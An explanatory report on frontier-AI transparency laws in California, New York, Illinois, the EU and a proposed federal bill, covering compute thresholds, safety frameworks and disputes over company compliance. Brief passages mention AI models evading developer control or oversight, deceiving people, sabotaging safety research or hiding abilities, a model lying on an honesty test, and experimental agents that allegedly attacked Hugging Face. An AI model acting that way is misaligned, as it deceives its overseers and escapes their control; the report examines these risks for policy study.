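# National transparency and oversight rules for frontier AI developers as a first step towards international agreements

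## What are these rules, and why might they come before an international agreement?

Transparency and oversight rules for frontier AI developers are laws that require companies training the most capable AI models to disclose the risks they see in those models and what they are doing about them. A typical law requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to a government office. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2024, and members of the US Congress proposed a national one in July 2026.

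Most of these laws are meant to protect people in the jurisdiction that passed them, but some researchers also see them as a first step towards an international agreement on advanced AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes that countries first regulate their own developers and that an international agency then check how well each country does so.

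### Frontier models and the companies that train them

In US law, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. During training, the developer runs text, images or other data through a network of numbers, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the numbers slightly to bring it closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, which is why these laws address theft.

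Each adjustment to a model during training requires arithmetic. One operation is a FLOP, and the total over a training run is the training compute. The legal threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that change how an existing model behaves.

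Belfield presents the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for what the model can do, and concedes that a rule tied to dangerous abilities would be more direct. But people often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will buy before training starts, so a rule based on compute can trigger scrutiny early.

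Compute also explains why so few companies are in question. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train, and its GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more. Belfield thought in 2024 that another ten-thousandfold jump was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, after total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up can raise that much, so international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies, by Belfield's count. Even fewer firms supply the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. All this assumes that more computation keeps producing better models. Belfield says the proposals would be much less compelling if that stopped, or if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary.

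Legislators have reached a similar view of whom to regulate. The opening findings of California's law mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The three state laws put most of their duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, described its target as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

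The rules also address very large harms. All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

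### Four kinds of rule

"AI transparency laws" can cover publication, confidential reporting, outside checking and the power to intervene. It helps to separate these because a country can have any of them without the others.

Published information is available to everyone, including foreign governments. In California, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Companies usually include this report in a longer document called a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

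Confidential reports go only to officials. In California, for example, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The statute exempts them from public-records requests and directs the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

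Developers write their own published plans and confidential summaries, so an independent audit adds an outside check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, sees the unredacted documents, and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own safety framework. This compliance audit differs from an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the safeguards are good enough in the first place.

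The rarest power is the power to intervene, which lets a government stop or restrict a model as well as learn about it. On June 12, 2026, the US federal government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The government used export controls, not an AI safety law. The state laws rely on fines after a violation, up to $1 million for the first.

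### From the 2023 order to the state laws

The United States began with compulsory reporting to the federal government under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in autumn 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Belfield groups the duties of that period into four kinds. Companies had to notify the government before a frontier training run, describe its physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. The order used the 10^26 threshold, and most state bills still do. But an executive order depends on continued presidential support, and Donald Trump's second administration turned federal policy towards deregulation and has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

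Meanwhile, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 (CSIS now counts twenty signatories). They promised to publish, before the next summit in France, the levels of risk they would watch for and what they would do on reaching each one. Nothing compelled them to follow through, and the Seoul Commitment Tracker, an independent tracker cited by CSIS, gave Anthropic a B– and every other leading developer a C or worse. California's legislature later made a similar complaint in its findings. It acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

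The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. It states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details.

California's first attempt was much more demanding than anything an American state has since enacted. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a full-shutdown capability (the "kill switch") and to have safety protocols and security in place before training began. It would also have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Operators of computing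 clusters would have had to know who their customers were.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after heavy pushback from industry. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025.

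SB 53, also by Wiener, was the result. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". It dropped the kill switch, the pre-training duties and the audits, and changed the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 15 days. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Like its predecessor, SB 53 covers only the largest models, so the objection in the veto message can hardly be the whole reason one bill failed and the other passed. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 demands much less.

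New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was narrowed similarly. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the final version closely follows California's definitions and disclosure duties but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

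Illinois, by contrast, restored the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its two most important requirements, a published safety framework and an independent audit, start a year later. Dougherty (2026) reported the act as a step towards a national standard built by the states in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

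Congress may set that standard itself through the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026. The bill would replace differing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with uniform national ones. Michigan and Massachusetts were discussing their own bills in mid-2026.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Passed, signed or proposed | Takes effect |
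|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | June 2024 | In stages |
| California SB 53 | In force | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed, not yet in effect | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed, not yet in effect | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed | July 23, 2026 | No date |

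### Why national rules might come first

Because companies train frontier AI models, a government that signs a treaty about them is making promises about what companies will do. It might promise other governments that nobody on its territory will train a certain kind of model, or that developers there will meet a certain standard of security. It can vouch for that only if it can see what the companies are doing. Until recently, governments mostly could not. They learned about a new model when the developer announced it, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them. National reporting rules would give governments information to back up their promises.

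National rules are also quicker to pass than international agreements, because a legislature doesn't need a foreign rival's consent. California enacted its law a year after the governor vetoed an earlier bill. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 but didn't have a model agreement on inspections like its current one until the early 1970s.

Belfield proposes four institutions that follow this order, with domestic regulation as the base. That regulation would expand in steps: developers could at first have to notify the regulator before a large training run, later to assess its risks, and eventually to get the regulator's approval. Reports about data centres could lead to audits of how companies use them, and developers' own safety tests could lead to independent tests that help decide whether a model may be released.

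An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would sit above these national regimes. It would write common standards, monitor whether countries and companies kept to them, and spread the benefits of the technology. At first, it would monitor mainly by reading documents. It would check whether companies had published what they promised, and whether their documents agreed with national law and with independent evaluators' findings. It would also check whether each company's security met the level its safety framework required for its models' abilities. Remote checks on chips would come later, and visits to data centres later still. Belfield points out that the IAEA's own first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

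A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part. Belfield models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state could not simply stockpile chips and leave, because each generation becomes outdated so quickly. The remaining institution, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out frontier training runs jointly, is more for building AI than for overseeing it.

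Proposals differ on what an international body would inspect. Belfield's agency would monitor firms and facilities directly. The International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 would instead certify jurisdictions, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. National rules matter in both designs, but under certification the international body would judge the rules themselves.

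Writing in September 2024, Belfield expected the agency to start among US allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The whole structure might take years or decades to build. Belfield's starting point was a federal duty to notify the government before a training run. American states have since begun to build the first of the four institutions, but with published documents instead of advance notice. The main duties in California's law apply when a model is released.

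## Which developers and models should be covered?

California, New York and the European Union all set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model, but the EU's main threshold is ten times lower than the American one and applies regardless of company size. The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its lighter duties, which cover documentation and copyright, start at 10^23. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act start at 10^26 and add the $500 million revenue test.

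New York's act originally set thresholds for a developer's spending on computation instead, at $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. CSIS thinks alarm at DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, probably prompted that clause. The final version of the act has neither test.

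Two proposals from mid-2026 define coverage differently. Anthropic (2026) suggested combining the EU's 10^25 threshold with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps 10^26 and sorts developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Only developers in the upper tier would face outside assessments of whether their safeguards are adequate.

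| Measure | Training compute | Company test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office | None |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
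| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

The choice between "and" and "or" determines whether the rules cover a developer that spends heavily but has no revenue. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI and sells nothing is exempt from the main duties in California and New York because it has no revenue. It would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act for the same reason, however much it spent, but Anthropic's version would cover it.

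The measures also differ in how their coverage can change. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The official would have to take account of better algorithms, which let developers build dangerous models with less computation. That is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do so. The European AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a weaker power, to report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required a new law. The clause was removed before the bill passed.

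### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. As the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated from the parameter count and the amount of training data that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

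Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

A model whose first training stage used 6 × 10^25 operations is over the EU threshold and under the American one. Suppose the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold too if the law counts reinforcement learning.

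American legislators have mostly settled on adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, as SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all do. The EU AI Act uses cumulative training compute, though the model in the example crosses its threshold before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's proposal refers to "training FLOP" without defining what counts as training.

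The later stages of training once used too little computation to matter. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that the first stage used to take about 99 per cent of the total. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected that share to grow.

Harder questions concern which computation counts as training. Developers now use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a legislature has to decide whether to count the computation used to write it. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, which raises the question of whether to count the repeated work. A future model might keep learning while customers use it, and then almost all of its computation could count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but in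 many different ways, and that a company close to the threshold would have a reason to choose the answer that keeps it below.

### What the thresholds catch

Few companies publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. By CSIS's count, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 included three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU's 10^25 threshold therefore covered about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26.

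These counts are rough. An Epoch AI list that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. On that list, GPT-4.5 is at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is above it, though Claude Opus 4 is not among CSIS's three. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move many models across a threshold.

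Forecasters expected the number of models above compute thresholds to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models over 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models over the EU threshold by the end of 2028. If these forecasts are right, a rule written for a handful of models would soon cover dozens or hundreds, which explains why the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold.

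So far, fewer models have exceeded 10^26 operations than projected. Secrecy may account for some of the gap, but developers have also learned to build capable models with less compute. Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used no more than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The disclosure does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

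That disclosure reveals a gap in the American laws. A developer that has trained one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it must publish transparency reports only for new models that are also above the threshold. If most of the year's Claude models were under 10^26 operations, California's law did not require reports on them. The EU's lower threshold makes this gap much smaller.

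The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance falls, which cluster around three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate, at which the same drop would take about seven months. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's estimate depends on subjective weights and uncertain compute figures, so the lower range is safer to plan on, though even that is fast for a law whose thresholds officials review every two years.

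Running a model is getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline, of five to ten times a year. These figures don't directly measure training costs, but they mean that an ability worth regulating soon becomes affordable to far more people.

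### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should define its coverage by company rather than by model. Their illustrative rule covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, and it performed better the longer it had to think. Many people had expected the next big advance to come from a much larger training run. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses to reason after it has been trained.

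They also point to dangers that have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together as one capable system. Banking law deals with a similar problem by supervising the bank itself, since a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

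A company-based law would also not need to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. The company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems.

Coverage could instead depend directly on whether a model has dangerous abilities, an option Anthropic's proposal leaves open for later. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about how to measure such abilities. Worse, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since they could avoid regulation by not finding any.

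They acknowledge that a company could try to avoid coverage under their plan by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. But they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws count affiliates to prevent this kind of splitting.

The more serious objection is that a spending test misses dangerous models built cheaply. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, regulating the biggest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They think strict controls on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation, so they put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.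 They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear among them first.

A spending test is a good way to identify the companies at the frontier, and the EU's power to designate models can cover a dangerous model behind the frontier. The two would work better together than either does with a fixed compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law combining a compute threshold with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

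### The hard cases

Dangerous abilities soon spread beyond the largest companies through open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Regulators cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so rules have to take effect before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

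GLM comes from a Chinese company, and foreign developers are harder for American laws to cover. Every Chinese model with a compute figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list was over 10^25 and under 10^26, so all of them would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) placed Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier of a public ranking of models in March 2026. The laws also differ in where they apply. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 sets no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. The FRONTIER Act extends to foreign commerce. Even so, American officials would have little power over a company that has no American office and simply posts its weights online.

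Models that a developer never releases are easy to miss because public counts leave them out. A rule that applied only on release would not cover a company using its most capable system internally for research. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train a frontier model, so coverage can begin before release. Anthropic proposes that developers' regular risk reports include any internal model substantially riskier than those they offer to customers.

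Smaller firms worry instead that the law will cover them by accident. As computation gets cheaper, more of them can afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold, and the cost of compliance could discourage start-ups and leave the market to the largest companies. This was among the most common criticisms of SB 1047. The objection is stronger in Europe than in America. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, and Anthropic's comments suggest that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which a well-backed start-up can raise. The EU act has no revenue test to protect such a firm, whereas the $500 million test in California and New York spares it the main duties.

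American firms that adapt other companies' models face a narrower problem. If a start-up fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the combined total exceeds the threshold even though the start-up added almost no compute. The law firm Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, but California does not.

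### Units for a later agreement

Suppose two governments promise to declare every training run over 10^26 operations, but only one of them counts reinforcement learning. That government would declare the model in the worked example at 1.1 × 10^26. If a company in the other country trained the same model, its government would record 6 × 10^25 and declare nothing. Both would have kept their promise, yet each could reasonably suspect the other of cheating. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of this problem among American states whose laws look alike. Rival powers would have no shared court to settle it.

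Revenue would be a worse common unit than arithmetic operations because it varies with exchange rates and accounting rules, and a state-run laboratory may have none. An arithmetic operation is the same everywhere, and inspectors might eventually compare declared totals with the chips a country has. Governments would still have to agree on details such as numerical precision. The FRONTIER Act counts "integer or floating-point operations" alike, although modern chips perform many more operations per second at low precision than at high precision.

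Countries would also need a way to lower the threshold together. backslashN considers Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

Before any treaty exists, developers could disclose how much computation went into each of their models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies already know these figures and could publish them immediately. If they listed the computation for initial training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, each government could use the same figures to calculate a total under its own rules.

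## What should developers have to publish?

California's and New York's laws, in nearly identical terms, require developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company handles catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report on each new frontier model. Neither law requires a developer to publish how much computation went into a model.

### The two documents

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The central ones are how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risks of internal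 use, including a model getting around oversight. Finally, it must explain how the developer draws on national and international standards and when it will update the framework.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change up to a month after the company makes it.

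A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It doesn't have to publish a report on a model that it keeps inside the company. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. The developer largely decides what counts as a substantial modification, since the statute requires it to explain in its framework how it makes that decision.

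Developers may redact the framework on the same grounds as the transparency report. They must keep the unredacted text of both for five years, which would let an investigator compare it with the published version.

The statute also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. In the discussion below *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, one reader argued that the ban gives companies a reason to talk less about catastrophic risk. Another replied that they have to publish their frameworks and risk summaries anyway. That addresses the concern for the required documents, but a cautious company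 can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts.

New York also requires large developers to disclose information about themselves. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, certain owners, and contacts for government inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if its ownership changes. The department will publish a list of companies that have filed.

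In the European Union, developers disclose more to the regulator and less to the public. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice write a model report for the European AI Office, normally before they put the model on the market. The report explains in full how the developer identified and measured the risks, what safeguards it chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore read details too sensitive to publish, but outside researchers and foreign governments may learn less than they would from an American system card.

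### Holding companies to their own words

SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety standards and methods, then requires the company to follow what it wrote (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS found that the state laws that passed, including SB 53, mirror what the industry was already doing.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model could help with biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it has broken the law and can be fined. If the framework promises outside testing only "where appropriate", skipping the test is probably legal.

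The first public dispute over such a promise came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models in that category, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

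OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

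OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, interpreted it and ran the tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to hold the company to what it wrote. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because both the framework and the system card were public.

The Midas Project has made similar accusations against two other developers, and Gallagher gives the group's own account of them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the earlier evaluation still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done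 further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

The accusation against xAI is simpler and predates SB 53. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Because the promise contained a number, anyone could compare it with the result. But a number can also become a target, and a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

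In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that the company's experimental AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how well it contained and monitored its models, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. The case is at an early stage. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

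### Promising less, and changing the promise

A company can avoid such disputes by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because it bans misleading statements in anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. But Anthropic can openly depart from that policy without breaking the law.

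In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but it is a real argument against strict promises in a framework that a company enforces on itself, since finding a dangerous ability would mean halting work while competitors continue.

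The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Some developers now make their commitments depend on what competitors do.

Readers often can't tell from a company's announcement how its framework has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength, as when "must" becomes "may". Zhu then checked whether someone reading only the company's explanation would learn of the change.

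In their explanations, companies did not clearly identify 64 per cent of material changes, including those they mentioned only in general terms. They gave no indication at all of 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. In nine cases, a developer changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

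The study has limits. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 cases individually, and no second person coded them independently. The percentages also count every material change equally, whether a company dropped a pledge to pause or narrowed a minor test. Still, the direction of the findings is hard to attribute to coding errors, because repeated runs mostly agreed on which changes were material.

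SB 53's requirement to publish a justification doesn't solve this problem. A company could write that it had revised its framework "to reflect advances in evaluation science" and never mention that outside testing had gone from compulsory to optional. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each change. The simplest method is a redline, a copy that marks all added and deleted text. Anthropic has published one for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu examined one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's other explanations clearly identified only three.

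### How good are the published documents?

Before SB 53 took effect, public disclosure seemed to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the drop may be because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies. But some developers had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

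Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments and results, with none of this detail, so a company could comply fully and still score poorly on the index.

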